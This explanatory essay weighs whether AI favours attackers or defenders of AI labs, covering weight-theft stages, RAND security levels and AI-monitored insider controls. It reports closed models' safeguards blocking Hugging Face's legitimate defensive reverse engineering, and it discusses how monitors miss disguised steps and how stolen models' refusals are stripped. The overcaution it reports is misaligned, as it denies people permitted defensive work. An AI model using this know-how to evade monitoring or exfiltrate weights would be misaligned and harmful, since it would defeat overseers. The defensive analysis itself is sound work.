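# Will AI help attackers or defenders of AI labs more?

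## What an AI developer has to protect and how it can be stolen

AI developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable AI models. Their models now write software and work alone for hours at a time, and the labs use them for research. Models with these abilities can also find security flaws in software and use them to break into computers. The labs are targets because they hold files that foreign governments, competitors and criminals want. Better models therefore help both the people trying to steal from the labs and the people guarding them, and researchers disagree about which side gains more.

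### What a lab holds

An AI developer's most valuable file contains the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A report on securing weights by the US research organisation RAND (2024) supplied much of the vocabulary used since. RAND's reason for guarding the weights first is that training packs every costly ingredient into one file. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense. To run the copy, the thief needs the model's architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights, and computers, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent for about 750 words.

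Labs also guard their training methods. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on protecting labs from the most capable states, says these are much harder to secure than weights because a valuable trick may be only a couple of lines of code. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects a thief to learn the architecture and little else from the weights file, but adds that an intruder who got far enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the methods too.

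An attacker may want to sabotage the training pipeline, meaning the data, code and machines that produce the next model, without stealing anything. Thiergart worries that a rival could corrupt the training data or the model in a way that only gradually degrades the result, and that a lab that noticed late might not recover the lost time.

Labs also have models that the public has never used. In August 2026, Axios reported on a model that Anthropic had no current plans to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that labs also keep versions without safeguards for testing, and models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour. Banerjee sees the strongest motive for theft in this category, because if an unreleased model multiplied a lab's research speed by five,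 a thief who ran it could get the same boost.

An intruder can also steal the use of a model without copying it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, the password a program uses to send requests to a model. They used it to reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The path stayed open for several weeks, though nobody took the model's weights. Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 and contained the access within 90 minutes.

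### Why a lab cannot undo the theft of weights

A lab can cancel a key, but it can't monitor a model or switch it off once the model's file is on someone else's computers. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

A stolen copy also comes without effective safeguards. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters for inputs and outputs. The filters run on the lab's servers, so the thief's copy doesn't include them, and further training can remove the refusals. Lahav and Nevo write in *The AI Security Landscape* that removing many of these protections is fairly straightforward for anyone with access to the system. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and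 can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says the same of open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights.

A break-in from November 2026 suggests that a thief can remove a model's refusals without losing much of its ability. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an intruder at the hosting company Prime Intellect replaced an open-weight model with a modified copy that refused almost nothing. When the company tested the copy on two benchmarks of general ability, the scores had not changed. This evidence covers one model and two tests, but it is consistent with what Lahav and Nevo say.

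How much a thief gains is less clear. Banerjee doubts that a state short of chips could make money by selling access to a stolen model, and thinks the weights lose much of their value if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a couple of months. Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, contrasts the few known thefts of models with the many complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on answers collected from theirs. The small number of known thefts is weak reassurance, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

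### The stages of a theft

A remote theft of model weights would have roughly five stages. AI could speed up the work of both attackers and defenders at every stage, although for the later stages this claim is based mostly on the kind of work involved and much less on recorded incidents.

An attacker first needs a way to run commands on a machine inside or close to the lab. This access may come through a vulnerability (a flaw in software or its configuration) or through an employee who opens a malicious attachment. The machine doesn't have to be important. RAND cites the breach of the password company LastPass, which started in a media program on an employee's personal computer, even though a patch for the flaw had existed for more than two years. AI lets an attacker examine more software and write more convincing messages than a human team could. Defenders can also use AI to search the lab's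 own systems for flaws and prepare fixes, but the fixes help only once someone installs them.

Attackers can also steal credentials, such as passwords, keys and login tokens, that make them look like legitimate users. In early October 2026, hackers used internal credentials of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for others, to enter customer accounts. They reached some partially built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Attackers can use AI to do the tedious work of searching stolen files for anything that gives them further access. The lab can use its own models to find exposed keys before attackers do and to flag logins that do not fit a user's habits.

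The intruder uses those credentials to move from machine to machine and gain wider permissions. This used to demand patience and skill, since the network is unfamiliar and most attempts fail. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes instructions that criminals wrote for hijacked AI models and that the security company Symantec captured that summer. They directed the model to scan for targets, break in and steal credentials for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Symantec captured them with a honeypot, a decoy system that never carried them out, so they prove what the criminals wanted but not that the agent could do it. Honeypots also help defenders at this stage, because an intruder who explores leaves traces. AI can search for those traces in far more activity logs than a security team could read.

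The fourth stage is reaching the weights. The weights are stored on servers in data centres, and the lab has to load them into working machines whenever customers use the model. An attacker looks for the least protected copy, or for a flaw in the programs that handle the file. In 2025 Thiergart said that weights were still sometimes kept on researchers' laptops. Lahav and Nevo mention a critical vulnerability in Meta's Llama software that let outsiders run malicious code on the server where the weights were. Both attackers and defenders can use AI to look for such flaws. The lab has the source code to work from, and it can also delete surplus copies, which is mostly a matter of deciding to do it.

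Last, the attacker has to copy the file out, a step called exfiltration. RAND expected leading models to take up terabytes, and transfers that large are easier to notice and slow down. A lab can impose an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. In a hypothetical case, a two-terabyte model would take 200 days to copy out under a cap of ten gigabytes a day. An AI system might help an attacker disguise the traffic or find a second way out, but neither would raise the cap itself. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

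Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that the larger danger is attackers who work faster and more broadly along the whole chain with fewer resources, whereas public discussion tends to focus on the first stage and on AI that writes exploits (working methods of using a vulnerability). Anthropic has a wide view of this, having also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it sees only the misuse of its own models that it detects.

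### RAND's attack routes and Security Levels

A remote break-in is only one way to steal the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. It included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it successfully, if several experts vouched for secret attacks that had, or if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely.

| Family | Routes | An example |
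|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A hidden backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation through the public service |
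| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that equipment leaks |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a small device in the office |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a vendor with access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee or placing a job candidate |

RAND treats only the first four families, which contain 15 routes, as digital cybersecurity proper. Its experts largely agreed about these families, but much less about physical intrusion, suppliers and spies.

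RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. For every route, the experts estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each class would be to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary protections. By these estimates, eight routes are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for at least one of OC4 and OC5. RAND also defined five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably withstand attackers of the matching class. The sketch of the SL1 attacker below uses the budget given in AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, which restates RAND's scheme.

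| Level | Example attacker it should stop | Some of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A hobbyist with up to $1,000 and several days | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | A professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
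| SL4 | A leading state-sponsored group on a standard operation | Limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | A top cyber power on one of its few top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels don't cover insiders, such as the lab's own employees, until SL3, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders or break into employees' devices. In 2024, RAND judged that no organisation could yet achieve SL5.

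The security levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers. Some thought that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Strong protection against one type of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so a lab with excellent network security can still have its weights stolen from one forgotten copy.

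RAND also scored what each class of attacker could do in 2024. If AI gives a criminal group abilities that only state agencies had before, a lab built to SL3 becomes less safe even if its defenses stay the same. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests this change has begun and says the newest models may rival some of the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

### Where the labs stand

Estimates of the labs' actual security levels are informal. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the labs do not publish them. Her impression was that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, the most advanced had perhaps started on parts of SL4, and some were far behind. That same month, Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic uses its own scale, whose numbers do not correspond to RAND's.

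The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and accepted Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2. xAI claimed that its security would stop a motivated attacker without state backing, which the post considered very implausible.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies as a group at about SL3 in 2026. It also finds some SL4 measures at Anthropic, which lets only approved programs run and caps outgoing data, though in the network and not yet in hardware. Compared with Thiergart's impression, this suggests that the labs rose by up to one level in about a year, but both ratings are outsiders' guesses and can't support a much stronger conclusion. A lab with SL3 measures can still make SL1 mistakes. The same essay lists lapses at Anthropic in March 2026, when a misconfigured publishing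 system revealed Mythos Preview early and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code.

None of these estimates puts any lab near SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page for the project Thiergart helps lead, expects that labs will by default automate AI research before they reach that level. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues argue in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that no company can handle state attackers alone. Several of them work for firms that sell security to labs, an interest they disclose, but RAND's definitions support their argument. Under those definitions, a lab at SL3 does not expect to stop even a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency, so a lab whose defenses only keep pace with such an agency's attacks would remain vulnerable.

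### Why research skill and hacking skill arrive together

A lab can't build a model that excels at research but is useless for breaking into computer systems, because the work is too similar. A researcher who wants to speed up a training run reads a large body of unfamiliar code, guesses what it does under odd conditions, writes a test, watches it fail and tries again. Someone looking for a vulnerability does the same, and differs mainly in what counts as success.

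Evidence from general-purpose models supports this. Thiergart cites o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that somebody used to find a zero-day (a vulnerability the defender does not yet know about) in the kernel, or core, of Linux, a very widely used operating system. Two later OpenAI models provide stronger evidence. OpenAI tuned GPT-5.4 Cyber for additional hacking ability. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that with GPT-5.5 Cyber, the company mainly made the model more willing to help with security tasks and did not aim for a significant gain in skill over the ordinary GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that abilities were rising quickly in every domain the institute tested, including cybersecurity. A shared cause could explain this pattern, but so could labs training for each ability separately.

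Refusals can keep customers from using the skill, but they do not reliably distinguish attack from defence. CBS News reports that when the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in on its own servers, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its reverse engineering as a suspected attack. Inside a lab, the model best able to find holes in the lab's defences may also be the unreleased one that thieves most want, and Thiergart argues that labs must treat such models themselves as a new kind of insider threat.

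### Two rates of improvement

Security researchers describe contests of this kind by the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. For an AI lab, the question is whether AI lowers the cost of a successful theft faster than the lab, also using AI, can raise it. If so, the lab becomes easier to steal from even as its security improves.

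AI could help defenders on average across the economy and still leave AI labs less safe, because a lab draws more determined attackers than an ordinary firm and cannot recover from a single loss of its weights. Suppose that each attempt on a lab has a 1 percent chance of success and that attackers make 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Now suppose AI halves the success rate of each attempt, which the usual measure would count as a clear win for defenders, but also makes attempts so cheap that attackers make 400. The chance of losing the weights rises to about 87 percent. Most companies could still be safer than before, since few of them would attract the extra 300 attempts. A lab's security therefore depends on whether its own defences improve faster than the attacks aimed at it, for as long as its weights are worth stealing.

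## The view that attackers will outrun the labs

Some security researchers expect labs to have models that a foreign government would put its full effort into stealing well before they can protect them, and expect AI to widen that gap. Sella Nevo co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on securing weights and now directs its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. He says in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview from July, that AI's hacking abilities will probably favour attackers in the near term and that defenders will need time to catch up. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, are pessimistic mainly because the strongest defences take so long to build.

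Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and the lab cannot undo the theft.
2. The attacker chooses the route, so a lab is only as safe as its weakest one.
3. Protection against the most capable states takes years to build, and a lab that starts late can't buy the time back.
4. A lab that slows down for the sake of security loses ground to rivals that don't.
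5. AI makes skilled attacks cheaper, so more groups become able to attack a lab.

None of these writers sets the argument out in exactly this form, and some of the premises have better support than others.

### One theft is enough

This premise is sound because a lab can't recall a copied file, but how much harm a single theft does is more debatable. The thief gets one model, which begins to fall behind once the lab trains a successor. Banerjee adds that labs might tighten security so much after a theft that the attacker gets only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if attackers got many.

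Stein-Perlman considers a model that would help a lab as much as making its employees work ten times faster. He estimates that it would only triple the overall pace of AI progress, because computing power matters more than labour. A thief could still use it to build the next model, so the stolen copy would keep its value for longer than an ordinary product. If rivals could take such models immediately, he argues, the developer couldn't give safety much priority without losing the race. His reasoning also implies that a thief with few chips would gain less than the lab does. A theft therefore does more damage as models get better at research, and the most damage when the thief is a state with large data centres.

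The sabotage that Thiergart worries about would remain a danger even if China caught up and no longer needed to steal. She doesn't know whether a sabotaged lab would have days, weeks or months to recover once AI does most AI research.

### The attacker chooses the route

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, described two successful attacks in a February 2024 talk. China stole plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into the less secure companies on the project and using that access to reach others, even though the intellectual property had cost more than $50 billion and the US government badly wanted to protect it. Lapsus$, a hacking group without state backing, got into the chipmaker Nvidia by tricking people, without needing zero-days, and took source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords.

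Labs also give attackers many ways in. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* notes that labs' codebases can run to billions of lines. Attackers can steal some secrets without a computer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some research methods. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room (The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*), and a model that reviews code would not have found the device.

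The weakest-route argument is easy to overstate, because an attacker who steals weights remotely has to get through several stages, and the lab may need to catch the intruder at only one of them. Suppose there are five stages and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of getting through each. The chance of completing the theft is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If AI raised the chance at each stage to 90 percent, the overall chance would be about 59 percent. Layered defences help a great deal, but modest gains for the attacker at every stage add up quickly. The argument is strongest where a route skips most of the stages, as an insider or a forgotten copy of the weights might allow.

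### Strong security takes years

The best source for this premise is the task force's draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Its hypothetical attacker is the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that labs must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. For example, security features in AI chips take years to develop, and a lab can't influence a chip unless it approaches the chipmaker during the design stage.

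The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology forecasts that automated AI research will by default arrive before SL5. The dates fit that forecast, since Thiergart and colleagues also cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. Even if the project succeeds, the defences could arrive in the same year as the models they are meant to protect, or a year later.

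Estimates of how long such a project takes are informed guesses, because nobody has timed one from start to finish. Stein-Perlman's impression from conversations with security people is that doing it in less than a couple of years would be prohibitively expensive. Ladish took from RAND's work that some of the research might take up to five years, and said he would love to be proved wrong.

RAND has since given him some reason for hope. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that RAND says can be built today with proven technology. The facilities would only run finished models, with limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit research, the main use for which the task force wants SL5, because researchers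 change the code constantly. The design still needs detailed engineering and prototypes. If RAND is right, a lab could protect a finished model sooner than the pessimists assumed, though only by using it very differently from a commercial product. The premise still holds for training and research.

### Rivals punish the lab that slows down

Nevo gives two reasons why the market won't fix the problem. First, a lab bears only a fraction of the harm from a break-in. If a foreign government planted backdoors for use in a future war, the lab's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Second, a lab that invests heavily in security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Stein-Perlman adds that labs can't demonstrate their security level to each other even if they want to, so each has reason to suspect its rivals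 of spending too little on security. When he wrote, the labs had committed in their published policies to only SL3 or SL4 for powerful models.

Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, described the same pressure, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. But the newspaper also reports, from one source, that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to its security infrastructure in August. If that is right, rivalry doesn't rule out large investments in security, even ones that slow a lab down considerably.

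Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, agrees that the main drawback of security is that it slows a lab down, but points out that a major incident would do so too, by destroying the lab's reputation. He concedes that people plan poorly for such incidents. His argument is strongest for incidents that become public, because a lab has a commercial reason to prevent an embarrassing breach but much less reason to prevent a theft by an intelligence service if customers and investors will never hear about it. This fits Ladish's expectation that the incentives might lead some companies to reach SL3 or even SL4, but not SL5.

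Nevo and the task force both try to get around the problem by having a lab, or the government, build what SL5 requires in advance and switch it on only when a model needs it. Nevo argues that this preparation doesn't in itself slow AI progress. But he expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks they are unlikely to exist without government support.

### AI makes skilled attacks cheaper

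Nevo bases this premise on how quickly each side can adopt new tools. An attacker can try a new model on existing flaws straight away, while a defender often has to evaluate the tool, get approval, coordinate with other teams and install it on critical systems. In *After Mythos*, written after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Rosen and Covino also expect defenders to adapt more slowly unless governments give them sustained support.

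Evidence that AI creates new attackers is recent. RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, giving AI tools to half of the 157 participants. The exercises included finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The AI tools made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then examined AI agents available in April 2026 and concluded that they made offensive skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

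If those results hold up, the premise went from doubtful to plausible within months. But the results concern novices, and a lab at SL3 should already withstand an opportunistic attempt by a professional hacker. Turning novices into such hackers would mostly endanger ordinary companies. For labs, it matters more whether AI can give a criminal group the abilities of a state. Nevo says in the RAND interview that models able to compromise an entire business network without a skilled human directing them could be widespread within a year. That would bring many more attackers, although an ordinary business network is a much easier target than a lab's weights.

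### Do weaker attackers matter when states are already the main threat?

Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that AI will enable many low-skilled groups to steal a lab's weights. Even if it did, he would worry more about states, which are more dangerous and already able to steal them. A report from April 2025, which Perrigo described in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, supports his ranking. If every datacenter was already vulnerable, as the report concluded, China didn't need better AI to get in, and AI can't have made the labs' position much worse.

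One reply is that AI may also let states run more operations at once. Ladish explains that advanced states can compromise almost any target but have to choose carefully, because each zero-day can cost millions of dollars and using one risks revealing it. AI that finds new flaws cheaply would let them attack more targets. If AI agents did three quarters of the work in a $1 billion operation at negligible cost, the same agency could run four such operations for the same money. This would undermine the difference between SL4 and SL5, which depends on states reserving their best work for a few targets. A lab built to withstand routine operations would start to face the stronger attacks that used to be rare.

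The reply is plausible, but so far it rests on reasoning about costs, not on a count of state operations. It also matters less for the leading labs, which Ladish expects to be near the top of the target list anyway. A second-tier lab or a supplier would have more to fear from an agency that could suddenly attack more targets. AI does not multiply everything a state needs, because recruiting a spy inside a lab still takes people and time.

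Weaker thieves might also use the weights differently. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model, since admitting to the theft would hurt it diplomatically, but he can imagine activists releasing one for ideological reasons. A published model is available to everyone rather than just the state that stole it, which is a reason not to dismiss weak attackers even if they succeed far less often.

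### What the pessimists concede

Stein-Perlman expects AI to speed up some security work dramatically before SL5 becomes necessary. So he thinks labs should perhaps focus now on work that AI won't speed up much and on work that will let AI take over other security projects later. A lab that followed this advice would start on buildings, chips and vetting now, and could leave some of the software to future models.

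In his essay, Nevo asks for government programmes to rewrite vulnerable software and to verify code by mathematical proof. In the RAND interview, he says he hopes for striking progress from AI in software and mathematics, possibly within a year, and that faster mathematical discovery could solve problems in security. If he is right, AI could do much of the software work he asks for. Ladish, too, thinks that powerful AI might give defenders an advantage of their own. The case for pessimism therefore depends heavily on the work that remains after the software is fixed.

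However, Stein-Perlman's advice carries a risk, because a lab that postpones software repairs until a later model can do them cheaply stays exposed to today's criminals.

### What this view predicts

If the pessimists are right, the first lab to automate most of its research will still be below SL5 when it does so, even if it has used its best models on its own defences. Optimists expect those models to improve security in time. Others think AI will help attackers first and defenders later, and Nevo's remark about catching up comes close to this view. Most organisations may be able to tolerate this delay, since a hospital can recover from an attack and be safer two years later, but a lab can't undo the theft of a model by improving its security afterwards.

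If the pessimistic view is right, serious thefts will also increasingly involve people, suppliers and hardware as AI removes software flaws. It also implies that no lab will adopt SL5 for its research until its rivals or the government act with it. If a lab did so alone, before automating its research, that would be strong evidence against the view.

A lack of reported thefts would be weak evidence against this view, since state operations rarely become public. In 2024 Ladish already expected that states had stolen weights or other important secrets from AI companies. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises that would produce better evidence. The US National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical intrusion and insider credentials. If those teams succeeded less often as both they and the labs adopted better models, the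 pessimists would have to reconsider.

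## The view that labs can secure themselves with their own models

A lab can use thousands of copies of its own best model to guard itself. Some researchers think this could make its security problem much easier than the pessimists expect, because the models that make a lab a target would also be available to protect it. Buck Shlegeris made this case in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, a June 2024 Redwood Research post. Shlegeris works on AI control, a field that looks for ways to get useful work out of AI systems that might misbehave. The post grew out of asking what would happen if a lab applied the same techniques to its human staff.

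People who expect AI to help defenders usually have in mind models that find and fix flaws in software. Shlegeris agrees that this is important, but his argument is about stopping insiders. Security specialists already know of policies that would stop many of them. Companies don't adopt these policies because they would take too many hours of human work, or because they rely on a trusted person to watch the others and nobody is left to watch that person. Both obstacles shrink if AI labour is cheap and the AI is trustworthy.

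He concentrates on insiders because most outside attackers first have to take over an insider's identity. If he is right, two of the pessimists' premises weaken. If AI agents run a policy in the background, it might take months rather than years to introduce, and a lab that adopted it might lose little ground to its rivals. Buildings, chips and staff vetting would still take as long as before.

### Four policies that are too laborious for people

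In Shlegeris's version of monitoring, an AI reads every command employees type, along with the surrounding context. It blocks very suspicious commands and alerts a colleague, but lets slightly odd ones run and marks them for review. If an engineer who normally maintains the customer website started copying model weights at midnight, the AI would hold the command until someone had asked why. Companies sometimes require a second person to approve sensitive actions, but they can't do this for every action without hiring roughly as many approvers as workers.

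An employee might still write a harmful command that looks harmless to the AI. So Shlegeris also proposes "trust displacement", in which the lab takes dangerous access away from people and has an AI do the work that required it. To restart a crashed training run, for example, an engineer may have to log in to machines that hold the weights. Under this policy, the engineer would instead ask an administrator AI, in plain English, to restart the run from the last saved copy. He hopes a thief would find it much harder to slip a hidden effect into an English description than into code.

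Fine-grained permissions give each person and program only the access the job needs. Security engineers have long recommended them, but they are tedious to set up. Shlegeris gives the example of SELinux, a set of tools for controlling permissions in detail on Linux. He says that almost nobody outside the military uses it because it is so annoying to configure, and that companies tend to choose a simpler product with a weaker security model. Even a simple script can need many rules. A script that scores a new model on a test has to read one file of questions, send them to the model and save the answers. It has no reason to open the weights file or contact the internet. Someone might need a hundred lines of rules to express this, and would then have to work out which permission they had forgotten when the script failed. An AI could write and debug these rules for every script in the lab.

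The last of his four policies is to investigate every alert. If a storage server contacts an unfamiliar address, the cause may be a routine update or the start of a theft. To find out, somebody has to read the logs and understand the program that made the connection. A busy security team does this only for the alerts that look worst and closes the rest, but AI agents could do it for all of them.

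Shlegeris says he is very unsure whether these policies would radically reduce security risk overall, and he doesn't claim they would make SL5 trivial. He is more confident that a lab with powerful AI could make it much harder for insiders to copy out large amounts of data. That would protect model weights, but not a short training method that an employee can memorise without typing any suspicious commands.

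### Finding one theft among a million actions

Human teams can't review everything because malicious actions are so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose staff and their programs take a million actions a day, and one of those actions is part of a theft. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless actions would produce about 1,000 false alarms. At 15 minutes per alert, checking them would take 250 hours a day, which is a full day's work for about 31 people. At most one alert would be real, so the reviewers would soon expect every alert to be false.

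Now suppose that a second AI reader investigates each alert and passes on only 1 percent of the false alarms. About ten remain, which one person can check in a morning. If the second reader also passes on the real alert, it is one in eleven instead of one in a thousand, so the person has good reason to read carefully.

So far the example assumes that neither AI misses the theft. If the monitor flags 90 percent of malicious actions and the second reader passes on 80 percent of those, only 72 percent reach a person (0.9 × 0.8). The second reader removes 99 percent of the false alarms but also some of the real alerts. A lab could make it less strict and pay for more human review. The last row of the table assumes that this less strict reader would pass on 5 percent of false alarms and 95 percent of real alerts.

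| Arrangement | False alarms reaching people each day | Hours to check them | Malicious actions that reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 1,000 | 250 | 90% |
| Strict second reader | 10 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Less strict second reader | 50 | 12.5 | 85.5% |

Monitors with a miss rate of 28 percent can still be useful, because a thief usually has to take several suspicious steps. If a theft required five steps and the monitors judged each one independently, the chance of missing all five would be 0.28⁵, or less than 0.2 percent. The judgements probably wouldn't be independent, though, since the same model reads every step and a disguise that works once is likely to work again. If it always worked again, the chance would stay at 28 percent. A lab therefore gains a lot from combining monitors that make different mistakes, such as models from different families or simple fixed rules that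 involve no AI.

### What OpenAI says it does

In 2024 Shlegeris wrote that labs were not planning measures like these. Two years later, OpenAI described a defence that includes some of them. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out four "pillars" of the company's security in the weeks after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own account of its security.

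The first pillar is securing OpenAI's code. Its coding agent, Codex, checks changes, looks for vulnerabilities and helps developers fix them before the software goes into use. Brockman says the company does not want a longer list of findings for people to check. OpenAI is also training models to write more secure code and aims to eliminate some classes of vulnerability from new code.

The pillar closest to Shlegeris's argument is the defence of running systems. AI now sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts and judges their importance before a person gets involved. The company is connecting more of these alerts to automatic responses within set limits, while people remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

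OpenAI also uses its models to search its own systems continuously for routes an attacker could take. The models look for software flaws, wrong settings, accounts with more access than they need, and unintended trust between systems. The fourth pillar is conventional security, such as isolated networks and careful patching, arranged so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail together.

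Alert triage matches Shlegeris's policy of investigating everything, and the search for accounts with too much access is a step towards fine-grained permissions. Brockman's post doesn't describe anything like trust displacement, in which employees would lose direct access to sensitive machines, and it is more about breaches in general than about the theft of weights.

Brockman's post does show that a leading lab trusts its models with a task that people once did, but not how well the models do it. He gives no figure for how many real attacks the AI dismisses, and the result in the example above depended on that number. He also recommends OpenAI's products to other companies in the post, and acknowledges that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks.

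There is some reason to doubt AI's judgement in triaging alerts. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* quotes Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used download tool cURL, who says language models are very good at finding bugs but "not super good" at judging how critical the bugs are. Stenberg was talking about flaws in code, not alerts about strange activity, but triage depends on the same ability to separate what is serious from what merely looks odd.

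Brockman gives a more concrete example from his personal website, a simple static site. He asked a publicly available OpenAI model to assess it, and in about 15 minutes the model found 13 issues, including a setting that let attackers forge emails from him. The model then fixed them in an hour, partly by clicking through his hosting service's control panel. Many of the issues were probably not exploitable on their own, and a personal website is very different from a lab. But these fixes are the kind of work Shlegeris has in mind, because Brockman had never found the time to make them and says he wouldn't have known offhand how to configure some of the settings.

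### What a lab knows about itself

A lab's defenders have information about its systems that an outside attacker lacks, and AI lets them use far more of it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists general advantages for each side. For example, attacks take time, which helps defenders, but defenders have to keep their systems reliable, which helps attackers.

One advantage is access to source code, the human-readable form of a program. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects attackers to concentrate on open-source software because vulnerabilities are easier to find when the source is available. But he believes that AI tools will soon be able to find flaws in a commercial product from a shipped copy alone. That would remove much of the advantage for a company that sells software to the public. A lab would keep more of it, because outsiders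 have no copy of the programs that manage its training runs or guard its weights. The advantage doesn't extend to the open-source components inside those programs, which attackers can study as thoroughly as the lab can. The lab would also lose the advantage permanently if an intruder stole its internal code.

A lab can also use the logs of what happens on its machines. Defenders have long applied machine learning to such records to recognise spam and malicious software, according to a Lawfare podcast. Those older tools mostly match patterns, but a language model can also read an engineer's message explaining why a strange transfer was necessary and check whether the explanation fits the code. An intruder sees only part of this record and has to guess which actions are normal for the employee whose account they are using.

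Defenders can also rehearse by attacking their own systems. A lab can do this every night, with full knowledge of how its systems work and without risking arrest. It learns from each failed attempt, while a real attacker who fails may reveal the method and lose access. Rehearsal costs money, however. Willison (2026) reports Drew Breunig's observation that the more the UK AI Security Institute spent on running Mythos Preview in its tests, the better the results were. Breunig concludes that organisations have a strong incentive to spend as much as possible on reviewing their own security.

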